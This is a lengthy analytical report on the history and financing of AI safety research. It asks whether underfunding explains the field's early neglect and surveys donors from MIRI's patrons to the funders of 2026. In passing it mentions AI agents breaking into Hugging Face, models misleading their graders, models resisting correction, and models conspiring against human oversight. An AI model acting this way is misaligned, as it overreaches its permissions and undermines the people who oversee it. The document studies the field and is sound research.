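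Universities also neglected these topics, which together made up 6% of their papers and 4% of the companies'. None of the papers on behaviour from either group dealt with addiction to AI systems or relationships with them. Because the gap appears in both groups, the profit motive can't be the whole reason for it. Keyword searches miss relevant papers that use other words, and many of the papers they find aren't about safety, including 74% of the medical papers.

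Some results could harm the company that produces them, because its records may reveal bias, leaks of private information or manipulation that could help somebody sue it. If a study costs 3 and adds an expected loss of 1 in court, a funder would have to offer more than 4 to make it worthwhile for the company. In the vocabulary of undone science, such a result is negative knowledge to the company and non-knowledge to everyone else. Companies may also do this research without publishing it. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and cite a report that Google DeepMind might be holding back research for competitive reasons.

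Nelson and Arrow's argument doesn't explain as well why companies study loss of control, since most of the benefit would go to other people. Strauss and colleagues think that commercial motives and a philosophy concerned with existential risk have both shaped the companies' research, and they regret both influences. Their project campaigns for companies to disclose more about the AI systems they sell, so they have their own point of view, but their explanation is plausible. Alignment research can make a product more useful and also appeal to employees who fear a catastrophe, in which case a company doesn't have to choose between the two motives.

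### What outsiders can't do

Defenders of the companies can reply that answering some safety questions takes models and computing power that only the companies have. Finding out whether a change in training makes a very capable model resist correction may require training it more than once. A university can run the experiment on a smaller model, but it can't be sure the largest models would behave the same way. In such cases, academic papers are lacking because academics couldn't do the work, not because they thought it unimportant.

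The reply is much weaker for the period before 2015. Neither Weld and Etzioni nor MIRI's researchers needed a company's model for their work, and academics could study safe learning with simulations or ordinary robots. The companies' advantage grew as AI research came to depend on very large models, so it can't explain why there was so little earlier research on loss of control.

Companies today also hold information about what happens after a model's release. Strauss and colleagues list records of user conversations, safety incident reports, data used to adjust models and internal test results. Outsiders mostly rely on public tests, incidents that reach the press and a few collections of conversations. Anthropic built Clio to study how people use its Claude models while protecting their privacy, but the tool covers people who use the company's own app, not those who reach the models through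 other businesses' products.

This makes the reply awkward for companies when the subject is harm to users. Only they can do some of the research, and they may also have the strongest reasons not to publish it. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved academics limited samples of the records and letting accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements. Under their proposal, regulators could demand whatever they needed, and companies that shared data would get some legal protection. Without some such arrangement, a donor could fund a university team for years and the team still wouldn't have the records it needed.

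## Whether funding explains the gap

In February 2014, almost a year before Elon Musk's donation, GiveWell asked Stuart Russell why AI researchers paid so little attention to long-term risks. According to *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (GiveWell, 2014), he replied that some researchers didn't take the subject seriously because they associated it with science fiction and with people who had few technical credentials. He said others took talk of risk as an attack on their field, and most were busy with more immediate problems. Russell thought the key obstacle was the lack of a technical framework to work in. He considered money from DARPA or the NSF "conceivable but unlikely" until somebody built one.

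In Russell's account, public money would arrive after researchers had defined the problem. The undone science argument holds only if funding mattered earlier, as a reason why they hadn't defined it. The four tests for undone science help show how much funding mattered at that stage, at least for research on controlling machines far more capable than those of the time, where the shortage was clearest.

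### Who asked, and for whom

The first test is whether outsiders asked for the research before the money came. *Timeline of AI safety* lists warnings by scientists and technologists such as I.J. Good, Vernor Vinge and Bill Joy between 1950 and 2000, but warning of a danger is not the same as asking for research on it. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, in 2000, and it went further by trying to do the research itself.

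Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher in Madison, Wisconsin, made the clearest request for public money. His *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (November 2014) called for public funding of research on how to keep AI from harming people. He thought MIRI was the most important source of money and research on the general problem, and he paid for his own work out of his pension. Neither Hibbard nor MIRI had much influence over public research budgets, so the argument passes the first test as worded.

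It is less clear that MIRI, a small institute living on donations, is the "civil society" that the concept assumes. Hess's *Mobilized Publics, Science, and Technology* includes engineers, entrepreneurs and religious reformers among the publics that may demand research, and MIRI fits easily among them. Its dependence on donors doesn't disqualify it either, since one of the cases that Frickel and colleagues studied was a cancer charity in Britain, where gifts have supported cancer research since the early twentieth century.

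But Hess also emphasises people in subordinate positions, such as patients and historically excluded groups, and MIRI's supporters don't obviously belong among them. In 2013 the institute received a single donation of about $525,000, according to a passage GiveWell quotes. That was roughly two-fifths of what it raised that year. The refinery neighbours could speak from their own exposure to pollution, whereas MIRI was asking on behalf of a public that mostly hadn't heard of the problem.

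Even sympathetic outsiders disagreed about what research to do. In October 2013, MIRI's leaders met Amodei, Steinhardt and Holden Karnofsky, who helped run GiveWell at the time. Karnofsky opened by saying that the three visitors often told each other how bad they thought MIRI's strategy was, according to the edited transcript MIRI (2014) published. If people this interested in the subject had such doubts, a public funder could have rejected MIRI's approach without rejecting the whole field.

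The argument passes the fourth test, on breadth of benefit, more easily. If highly capable AI could escape human control, research that prevented this would benefit almost everyone, including people who opposed funding it. GiveWell also expected much of the research to overlap with work on nearer problems such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. The size of the benefit was much less certain than its breadth, because it depended on how likely the danger was.

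### What the AAAI panel recommended

Leading AI researchers had considered that question in 2008–09, on a panel the AAAI convened on the long-term future of the field. The AAAI asked them to examine the "myths and potential realities" behind people's anxieties and to consider whether guidelines or policies should constrain autonomous systems. The panel included Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, and Oren Etzioni, who had co-written the 1994 call to make software agents safe.

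The panellists talked by email and phone for several months, then met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. The organisers chose Asilomar partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) summarises the work of three subgroups.

- *Pace, concerns and control.* The doubts about an intelligence explosion and the call for research on verifying complex systems both came from this group, which was equally sceptical about a large-scale loss of control. Some panellists also wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion and estimate its likelihood and risks.
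- *Shorter-term challenges.* This group favoured research on privacy, on machines that explain their reasoning and goals, and on smooth handovers between machines and people. It also recommended preparing for malicious software that learns.
- *Ethics and law.* This group discussed who should be liable when an autonomous system causes unforeseen damage, and how people might respond to machines that appear to have feelings.

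The first group also suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. Horvitz and Selman don't give detailed reasons for this confidence, though they mention that AI researchers found the field's progress somewhat disappointing.

Later accounts of the panel differ. Russell told GiveWell that the panel mainly concluded that such technology was too far off to be a present concern, while Hibbard noted both its scepticism and its call for research. Dietterich found the meeting interesting but thought it produced few concrete results, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014). *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the later Stanford project of that name back to the panel, and the project included loss of control among its subjects.

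The panel's members were too prominent in AI to count as outsiders, so their recommendations don't help with the first test. The panel also had no grants to offer, and in its interim report it didn't ask any particular agency to pay for the work.

### Could anyone have done the work?

The best alternative to the funding explanation is that the research couldn't be done, because the machines it concerned didn't exist. Researchers didn't know what kind of machines to expect. Selman recalls in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, that many researchers had moved away from neural networks and that nobody predicted how well the networks would work with far more data and computing power. Someone who set out in 2005 to make advanced AI safe might have spent ten years on systems that reasoned with logic, and learned little that applied to neural networks.

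Dietterich gave GiveWell an example of how limited the available machines were. In the 2000s he worked on CALO, a DARPA-funded assistant that learned from experience. It could run for only about a week before its memory filled the disks, so nobody could have used it to observe a machine improving itself without limit.

This objection is convincing for research that examines or trains very capable models, such as experiments on whether they resist correction. It is much weaker for questions that researchers could study on paper or with simple machines. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research (2025)* credits a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning philosophical worries into five technical problems. Each problem had a version that researchers could study before 2015 and a harder version that they could only study later.

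| Problem | What researchers could study before 2015 | What needed more capable systems |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Software that frees disk space without destroying valuable files | Damage by agents that act in many settings at once |
| Reward hacking, or earning reward in an unintended way | Controllers that exploit flaws in a simulator | Models that mislead the people grading them |
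| Scalable oversight, or supervising work that people can't fully check | Assistants that pass difficult decisions to a person | Supervising a system more able than its supervisors |
| Safe exploration | Helicopters that learn with fewer crashes | Agents that try out new actions on live computer networks |
| Robustness to distributional shift, or coping with unfamiliar conditions | Robots that recognise situations beyond their competence | Unfamiliar failures in very large, general models |

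Studying the problem of specifying goals did not require a machine. In a 2014 online discussion that GiveWell quotes, Russell considered a system that optimises a function of several variables when its objective depends on only some of them. The system will often push the other variables to extreme values, which is harmful if people care about one of them.

Suppose a delivery robot can choose any speed *v* from 0 to 10. It saves time worth *v* but breaks goods worth *v*²/8, so its value to the owner is *v* − *v*²/8. The best speed is 4, which gives a value of 2. If the programmer tells the robot only to save time, it will choose 10, and the value will be −2.5, so the owner would do better to leave it switched off. A more capable robot that could reach a speed of 20 would have a value of −30. Anyone could have worked this out in 1990, but it doesn't solve the harder problem of writing down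 everything people care about.

One possible solution was for machines to learn people's preferences, and Ng and Russell had published algorithms for a closely related problem in 2000. Steinhardt explained in 2015 why learning preferences might be harder than learning facts. A machine can detect a false belief about the world when its predictions fail, but it may get no such signal if it has learned the wrong values. He thought researchers could already make important progress on value learning, verification and transparency. He was advising Open Philanthropy on the subject and so was not a neutral judge, but these projects did not require a highly capable AI.

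Safe exploration was feasible, and researchers were already working on it. Dietterich described robots that keep themselves safe in new environments as a major area of research, and noted that the military had funded some work on machines that consult a human operator when a decision is difficult. These questions pass the second test, but they hardly count as undone. The research that was both feasible and missing was mostly theoretical, such as work on how a strong optimiser might misuse a flawed goal and how to design one that accepts correction.

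Russell proposed a modest start to such research, a retreat of one or two weeks for about a dozen researchers, which would take at most 24 person-weeks. He expected that publishing a framework and getting some useful technical results would take a few more years, after which public agencies might fund a full programme. He also thought the case for waiting was weaker in 2014 than it had been five to ten years earlier. Premise 2 is therefore reasonably well supported for a small theoretical programme shortly before 2015, but less so for 2005, and it is false for most experiments on highly capable systems.

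The *Expert Survey (2025)* on research priorities in AI reliability and security makes a similar distinction. Respondents rated research areas separately for importance and tractability, and an area counted as tractable if $10m over two years would bring substantial improvements. If an important area is tractable but neglected, funders' choices are a plausible cause, whereas an intractable area may need much larger and longer investments. The survey did not cover the period before 2015, but the same test is useful for that period. In 2009, $10m could have paid for a lot of theoretical work, but not for experiments on modern language models, which did not exist yet.

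### A remote risk

Many researchers may have judged the risk too remote to deserve their time. Research on loss of control would then have been negative knowledge to them, meaning knowledge not worth pursuing. Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, came close to this view. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), he thought advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years. He considered computer viruses and privacy more serious, partly because criminals gain from writing viruses while researchers have few incentives to build a dangerous AI. He still thought it sensible to give the question "at least a little bit" of thought.

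Dietterich similarly saw no evidence that a chain reaction of self-improvement was likely, though he didn't rule it out. Both had defensible reasons at the time. Their views are also compatible with a small research programme, since a problem 30 years away may take 30 years to solve. GiveWell cited surveys in which many AI researchers gave a substantial probability to machines doing most human jobs within 10 to 40 years, so expecting such machines fairly soon was not a fringe view by then.

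Two pieces of evidence favour disbelief over funding as the main cause. Russell told GiveWell that he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" in the late 1990s and came away thinking that most AI researchers had little interest in where major advances would eventually lead. They could have discussed the subject without a large grant. Selman's explanation of why opinion later changed also has little to do with money. In his account, the warnings at the time of the panel came from outside AI and seemed too alarmist. Five years later a good fraction of researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear.

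Other evidence suggests that funders did contribute to the gap. Dietterich told GiveWell that the AI community regarded safety research as legitimate, but that funding agencies tended to be less interested in it than in improving what AI systems could do. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence (2016)* describes American researchers who did socially beneficial work in their own time or with the few available grants, and others who relied on military and intelligence money, sometimes grudgingly. The paper covers much more than safety, but both sources indicate that some researchers would have chosen different work if it had been funded.

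Frickel and colleagues borrow the phrase "mobilization of bias" to describe how a dominant approach can keep a possible line of research from ever being spelled out. In AI, disbelief and funding could reinforce each other this way. Researchers who expect reviewers to find a topic silly won't write the proposal, and reviewers who never see such a proposal have no reason to reconsider. Russell's missing framework would have made the problem worse, since applicants couldn't show reviewers what progress would look like.

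By the third test, the neglect was systematic in that it lasted for years and followed from a common habit of judgement. But the habit seems to have started among researchers, and funders that relied on their advice then reinforced it. Premise 4 is therefore true only in a weak form. Funding decisions probably helped keep the research small, especially at the NSF, but there is little evidence that they were the main cause.

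### Three hundred applications

The response to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 call for proposals looks like the strongest evidence for the funding explanation. In March 2015, *AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015) reported about 300 applications requesting a total of about $100m, for a round with only about $6m to give. An agency might reasonably conclude from this that the researchers were already there and lacked only money.

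The timing supports that reading, because applications were due on 1 March, about six weeks after the institute announced Musk's donation, and researchers with no previous interest would have had little time to develop an idea. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the call was the first to offer money explicitly for mainstream academic work on AI safety. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two stages of review, perhaps because the grants were so small, so the final list may understate the amount of serious interest.

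But applying was very easy. The first stage required only 300 to 1,000 words, according to the call that Hibbard (2015) forwarded to a mailing list in *Request for proposals*. It was open to people in computer science, law, ethics, economics, public policy, education and outreach. Dividing $6m by 300 applications gives an average of $20,000 each, which is an excellent return on a page or two of writing, even for someone who only wanted to continue an existing project under a new name.

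Open Philanthropy's staff saw the proposals and thought them strong overall, but found significantly fewer very strong ones than the institute had estimated. They also thought it fairly likely that some of the winners could have found money elsewhere. Two years later, in the *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), they were more worried about researchers presenting work they would have done anyway as safety research. They also judged, with low confidence, that nine of the 37 funded projects were promising and unlikely to have happened without the round. This suggests that a lack of funding was holding back some promising research, though far less than $100m worth.

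The number of applications is weak evidence that researchers had been waiting for money, because a large number would also be likely if most were relabelling their work. Suppose the chance of getting 300 applications was 80% in the first case and 60% in the second. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should then put the probability of the first at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%. The percentages are invented, but similar ones would also have little effect.

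A third explanation is that the interest was real but new. By early 2015, machine perception had improved, Bostrom's book had come out and well-known researchers had signed the open letter. The same call in 2005 might have drawn 30 applications. Dietterich had predicted in April 2014 that grants would make academics more interested in safety. He was probably right, but creating interest is different from releasing interest that a funding system has held back. The rise in publications from 2015 that Juric and colleagues found can't be used to decide between these explanations, because the money and the technical progress arrived at nearly the same time.

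### What the archives could show

Declined proposals would be much better evidence than the number of applications. The NSF keeps its own confidential, and Open Philanthropy said it could not share those from the 2015 round. Historians with access to the NSF's files from 2000 to 2014 could look for proposals on controlling highly capable AI and compare the reviewers' reasons for turning them down.

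Finding twenty such proposals that reviewers thought sound but that fitted no existing programme would strongly support premise 4. If the reviewers had instead dismissed the risk as fantasy, the deeper cause would be disbelief, which the panel system turned into refusals. Reviewers' complaints that nobody could test the results would support the claim that the work was undoable. Finding only one or two proposals in 15 years would suggest that researchers had hardly tried, though some might have stayed away because they expected to be rejected. Letters to programme managers, abandoned drafts and interviews like Kempner's would help identify them. DARPA's records of ideas that managers considered and dropped would also matter, since an idea could fail there without a full proposal.

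For the 2015 applications, historians could compare each proposal with the applicant's papers and grants from the previous five years, then see what the rejected applicants did next. If most of them carried on with nearly the same work under its old name, they had probably been relabelling it. If they had proposed something new and then returned to their earlier subjects when the money didn't come, the case that a lack of funding had suppressed the supply of research would be much stronger. Drafts or failed applications from before 2014 would be especially valuable, because they would show that the interest predated both the donation and the progress in machine perception.

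## How private donors paid for AI safety research

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, the oldest institute in AI safety, in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than people at every cognitive task. The institute turned to the dangers of such AI only in 2005, according to Campos and Schiff. Its first donors had paid for a few people's time, and those people changed their minds about what to work on.

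### Patrons and small donors, 2000 to 2014

For most of this period the field depended on a few rich individuals and many small gifts. Peter Thiel, a technology investor, became the Singularity Institute's lead donor. Open Philanthropy notes that Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, was another major supporter and later co-founded the Future of Life Institute and a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in the mid-2000s with money from James Martin, a writer on computing.

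Records of how much donors gave are incomplete before 2013. That year, one gift made up about two-fifths of MIRI's income, so losing that donor could have forced it to dismiss staff.

Some early donors were also investors in AI. Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, and Thiel became the company's first investor. The same small network was therefore paying for warnings about highly capable AI and for an attempt to build it. The second attracted far more money. In 2014, Google bought DeepMind for over 300 times MIRI's revenue that year.

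At least one potential funder, Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, held back after reviewing the Singularity Institute in 2012 and coming to a negative conclusion. A bad review matters more when there are few other donors to approach. Four years later Karnofsky was building what became the field's largest grant programme.

### Thirty-seven projects

The 2015 round is the first with records good enough to trace the money from donor to project. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, and Elon Musk announced his $10m gift soon afterwards. The institute planned to spend about $6m of it on a first call for proposals, for work lasting up to three years from that September. The institute invited proposals for projects by individuals or small teams, and for new centres on AI policy and forecasting.

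The institute listed the computer science research it wanted under four headings: verification, validity (making sure a system that meets its specification doesn't behave badly anyway), security against manipulation by outsiders, and human control over a system once it was running.

Open Philanthropy followed the round closely because it was considering adding money. One of its programme officers read the first applications with Dario Amodei and concluded that $6m would leave promising proposals unfunded. Around May, Open Philanthropy told the Future of Life Institute to expect at least $1m more. Its staff attended the review panel's meeting in late June and then settled on $1,186,000, the amount needed to fund every proposal the panel had judged strongest.

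The panel chose 37 of nearly 300 applications, or about 12%. Applicants had asked for nearly $100m in total, about $330,000 each, and the round paid out only about 7% of that total, so the competition was tougher than the 12% success rate suggests.

Musk's $6m and Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 add up to almost $7.2m, but the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts the amount awarded at $6.5m. Much of the difference probably comes from a condition on Musk's gift, which the institute had to spend evenly, at $2m a year for three years. Most applicants also wanted equal yearly payments, so every project that ended after one or two years left some of the later money with no project to fund. Open Philanthropy's grant could cover the shortage in the early years. This table uses invented yearly figures to show how the round could have reached $6.5m.

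| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the projects | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 6.5 |
| Paid from Musk's gift | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Paid by Open Philanthropy | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

If this is roughly what happened, Musk's $6m was an upper limit and the round did not use all of it. The average grant was about $176,000 based on the institute's total, or $194,000 if the whole $7.2m was distributed.

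Spread over three years, $6.5m is about $2.2m a year, more than MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute together spent in 2014. But the new money covered a much wider range of subjects. Some of it clearly went to safety in the narrow sense. MIRI planned simple mathematical models of an agent that accepts correction. Another project concerned an agent that rewrites itself only after proving that the new version is safe. Such an agent has to rely on the new version's proofs, and Gödel showed that no consistent and sufficiently strong proof system can prove its own consistency. The researchers wanted to build a small working example of some partial solutions.

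Other grants funded safety research in the broad sense, including projects on AI that explains its decisions and systems that notice unfamiliar situations. Grants also paid for studies of the economic effects of AI and of human control over weapons, a one-day meeting in Washington on the future of work, and a series of workshops at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. One researcher received money to work out which kinds of AI safety research the field should fund.

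### How the conditions shaped the research

The institute would pay no more than 15% for overheads, the money a university takes from a grant for buildings and administration. If the cap applied to the direct costs of the research, a grant of $250,000 left about $217,000 for the research. A university that normally adds 50% would need a grant of about $326,000 from a funder that paid its usual rate to do the same amount of work. The institute made a similar point when it asked applicants to keep their budgets low.

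The cap made Musk's money go further, but it also made the grants less attractive to universities. Some applicants didn't know whether or when to negotiate it with their employers. A small non-profit would probably have found the cap easier to accept.

The institute also told finalists by email that it expected requests for $250,000 to succeed much more often than requests for $500,000, and requests for $100,000 to succeed significantly more often still. After overheads, $100,000 leaves about $87,000, or $29,000 a year over three years. At most American universities, that would not pay for one full-time doctoral student, but it could pay for a workshop or part of a theorist's time.

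Open Philanthropy thought the pressure on budgets might partly explain why deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. Deep learning research needs computing power and people whom companies were then hiring at high salaries. Another possible explanation is that, given those salaries, deep learning researchers needed a small grant less. But if Open Philanthropy was right, advice about budgets steered the first round away from the method that would soon dominate AI, without anyone deciding that it was unimportant.

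The equal yearly payments seem to have affected the length of projects more than their subjects. Open Philanthropy looked for one- and two-year projects that could spread their costs over a longer period, and many of the applicants it approached agreed.

### From millions to hundreds of millions

Much larger sums followed within months. In December 2015 Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others announced commitments of $1bn to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. OpenAI intended to build AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and to make sure everyone benefits. Donors who worried about highly capable AI could now pay people to build it carefully, as well as people outside the companies to study the risks.

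Open Philanthropy began its own AI programme in 2016 under Karnofsky, and by 2023 it had given $330m, according to Campos and Schiff. Some of this went to universities. In 2016 it gave about $5.5m to start Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell leads. From 2018 it paid for fellowships for doctoral students in machine learning. It also supported MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, along with conferences, internships and independent researchers.

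Open Philanthropy came to interpret risks from advanced AI broadly, as its list of grants in that area shows. It funded research at the University of Texas at Austin that combined AI safety with computational complexity theory. It also gave SecureBio $37,000 to improve tests of AI systems, Speculative Technologies $500,000 for a leadership training programme, and SeedAI $1.61m in general support. The list's total is therefore higher than the amount given for research.

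The most disputed grant was $30m to OpenAI in 2017, more than four times the entire 2015 round. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Critics say the money helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up the progress they fear. Defenders reply that without the grant OpenAI would have raised the same sum slightly earlier or from someone else, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy a say in OpenAI's approach to safety.

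The defence is plausible about speed, since $30m was only 3% of the commitments announced in 2015, but it is harder to reconcile with a claim of great influence. If OpenAI could easily have replaced the money, it had little reason to give up much control for it. A board seat might still have been valuable, depending on what its holder could persuade the other directors to do.

In 2019 Tallinn set up a separate fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, in which part-time recommenders advise on applications. By 2023 it was giving $33m a year. He favours several restrictions on AI, such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches, as well as projects that show how people could use AI well.

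The FTX Future Fund grew faster but lasted less than a year. It began in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and had given about $32m to AI safety projects by August, nearly five times what the 2015 round had awarded. FTX went bankrupt in November and the fund shut down. Many recipients of money paid out after mid-August had to return it. This left them worse off than a rejection would have, because they might already have hired people in the expectation of keeping the money.

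After ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention in late 2022, donors moved more of their money into policy and governance but kept funding technical work. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40m over five months, roughly six times the 2015 total, and the foundation said it could spend substantially more on good applications. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5m, so applicants no longer had to fit their work to a very small budget. The foundation asked for only a 300-word statement at first, partly to find out how many researchers would apply.

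Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas. It starred the eight it was most eager to fund, such as tests of whether human oversight would still work if AI models conspired against it. It used daggers to mark three others that had a high bar for funding. Those three were new kinds of model that are easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence.

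The balance between deep learning and conceptual work had almost reversed since 2015. The first round had included little deep learning, but nearly every area in the 2025 list concerned large language models, which are built with it. The early institutes had done mainly conceptual work, which now had to meet a higher standard for funding. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew.

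### The largest donors in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Its main funders are still Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, but it now seeks other donors who give more than $250,000 a year.

The best recent overview is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, an online platform that itself makes grants. The table lists the largest funders in the bulletin's update of 1 November 2026. Some figures are Manifund's best guesses from public information.

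| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Finds most grantees through its own research |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Biological and cyber defence, model safety, effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Advises large donors |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
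| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Safety work in Europe and Asia, international cooperation |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Grant rounds with part-time recommenders |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Similar rounds, intended to be quicker |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Academic research |

Including four smaller funders, the amounts total about $566m for 2025 and $1.85bn for 2026. The 2025 total is more than 300 times Farquhar's estimate for 2014, but he counted a much narrower range of work. Coefficient Giving's $1bn is for catastrophic risks in general, so part of it will probably go to subjects such as pandemics. The totals also include some money twice, because these organisations give to one another.

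Part of the 2026 total may arrive late or never. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130m in grants to make society more resilient to AI, but by November it had not published a list of them. But Coefficient Giving's public database also leaves out some very large grants, including $160m to an organisation called Resolution and more than $70m over two years to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI under control. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) gives $36m for Redwood, which may be about one year's share of that grant.

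Coefficient Giving provided 72% of the 2025 total and expects to provide 54% in 2026. This drop may overstate how much less the field depends on Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main funder, because he also gives through other funds. He joined Tallinn as a funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, supplying $29m of the $63m it recommended, and was one of the first funders of Lightcone Commons. An applicant whom Coefficient Giving rejects can therefore try other evaluators, but some of the money will still be Moskovitz's.

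### Money from the AI companies

The next large donors will probably be people who became rich from AI. Anthropic sold shares to the public in autumn 2026. The company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven founders say they will give away 80% of theirs, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the share sales of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

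Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has projected that AI wealth will add about $40bn a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if both companies list their shares. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would be $400m a year, about what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025. A 5% share would be $2bn, more than the total Manifund's funders expect to give in 2026.

Donors whose wealth is in AI shares could make safety research depend on the success of the companies it examines. Stan makes this point about Redwood, which OpenAI called in after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Redwood could investigate because a donor had already paid for its staff. If donors' wealth is in AI shares, a fall in those shares would reduce the money available for such investigations.

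In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted reported an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily exposed too. Another commenter replied that funding would matter much less after a crash, presumably because AI progress would have slowed. But an institute would still have to pay salaries during the slump.

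Funders have tried to protect their independence in different ways. Astralis takes no money from the major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in AI companies, but by default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to avoid having a financial interest in companies that its policy grants might affect. This policy covers Coefficient Giving's own investments but not its donors' personal fortunes.

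Companies also give directly, often in a form that limits how researchers can use the gift. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models, to people who study the safety of models that anyone can download. Researchers can use the credits to run experiments on these models, but not to pay a lawyer or a philosopher, or to cover a student's rent.

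### What a grant can do

The simplest way a donor can support research is to pay someone a salary to work on a question for a year instead of teaching or taking a job in industry. The speed of a grant can matter as much as its size. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that became a grant-maker, decides on its smallest grants in five days on average, whereas an academic who applies to a public agency may wait months.

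Donors can also give a topic a name. The 2015 call had some effect even on the roughly 260 applicants who received nothing, since each had written at least a page about how their work might make AI safer. Naming a topic costs little, and people may keep using the name after the funding ends. Coefficient Giving tried this on a larger scale in September 2026 with *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start new safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200m. The call describes "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns", which sounds much like undone science, except that the funder identifies the gap and looks for outsiders to fill it.

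Once several groups are working on a topic, donors have to choose among their agendas. The stars and daggers of 2025 are an example of doing so openly. Some donors try to share that choice among more people. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* reports that 22 experts with their own budgets have made 331 grants worth $5.1m, an average of about $15,400. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also delegates, expected to spend $2m to $4m on its Freedom Track in 2026 but ended up recommending $31m, more than in either of its other two tracks.

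Donors also pay for training, which has slower effects. The MATS programme pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about six months. BlueDot received $25.6m from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,200, many of them to individuals. Funding training can change a field for decades, because trainees go on to supervise others. Trainees also tend to take up their mentors' research questions, so a donor's choice of mentors may matter more than any later choice of projects.

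Finally, a grant can reassure other funders. In its email to the 2015 finalists, the Future of Life Institute suggested that they accept a small grant and use its success to win a larger one. Tallinn has formally tied some of his giving to other people's. He promised Lightcone Commons $10m if others gave another $10m. For a prize to encourage AI companies to inspect one another's security, he offered $5m outright, plus $1 for every $2 from others, up to another $5m. If others gave $10m, the prize would reach $20m.

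Matching works well when donors are waiting for one another, because each can commit without fear of being the only one. Open Philanthropy's partnership with the NSF offered a public agency this kind of reassurance. Matching can also make support look broader than it is. If four funders join because they trust a fifth's judgement, the project has five donors but has had only one serious review.

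## Whether the money changed what was studied

Spending on AI safety almost doubled in 2015, from $1.75m to $3.28m, but that year's grant winners had probably not spent any of their grants yet. In his estimates for AI Impacts, Farquhar assumed that they spent nothing until 2016, because money usually takes months to get through university bureaucracy. He attributed most of the 2015 increase to growth at MIRI and the first company researchers. MIRI also relied on donations, so donors paid for part of the increase, but Musk's gift can't explain it.

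The fifth premise of the undone science argument is that donors' money changed which questions researchers studied. Growth in spending alone does not show this, because researchers can receive more money and carry on with the same work.

### From two programmes to more than fifty

In 2014, about half the field's money went to long-range strategy at the Future of Humanity Institute and half to mathematical research at MIRI. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had explicit AI safety programmes. Technical research had expanded to include preference learning, robustness and transparency, and some groups had begun outreach, ethics research or training in rational thinking.

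| Year | Estimated spending | Main source of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75m | |
| 2015 | $3.28m | MIRI and the first company researchers |
| 2016 | $6.56m | Grants from the 2015 round, more company spending |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5m | New academic centres |

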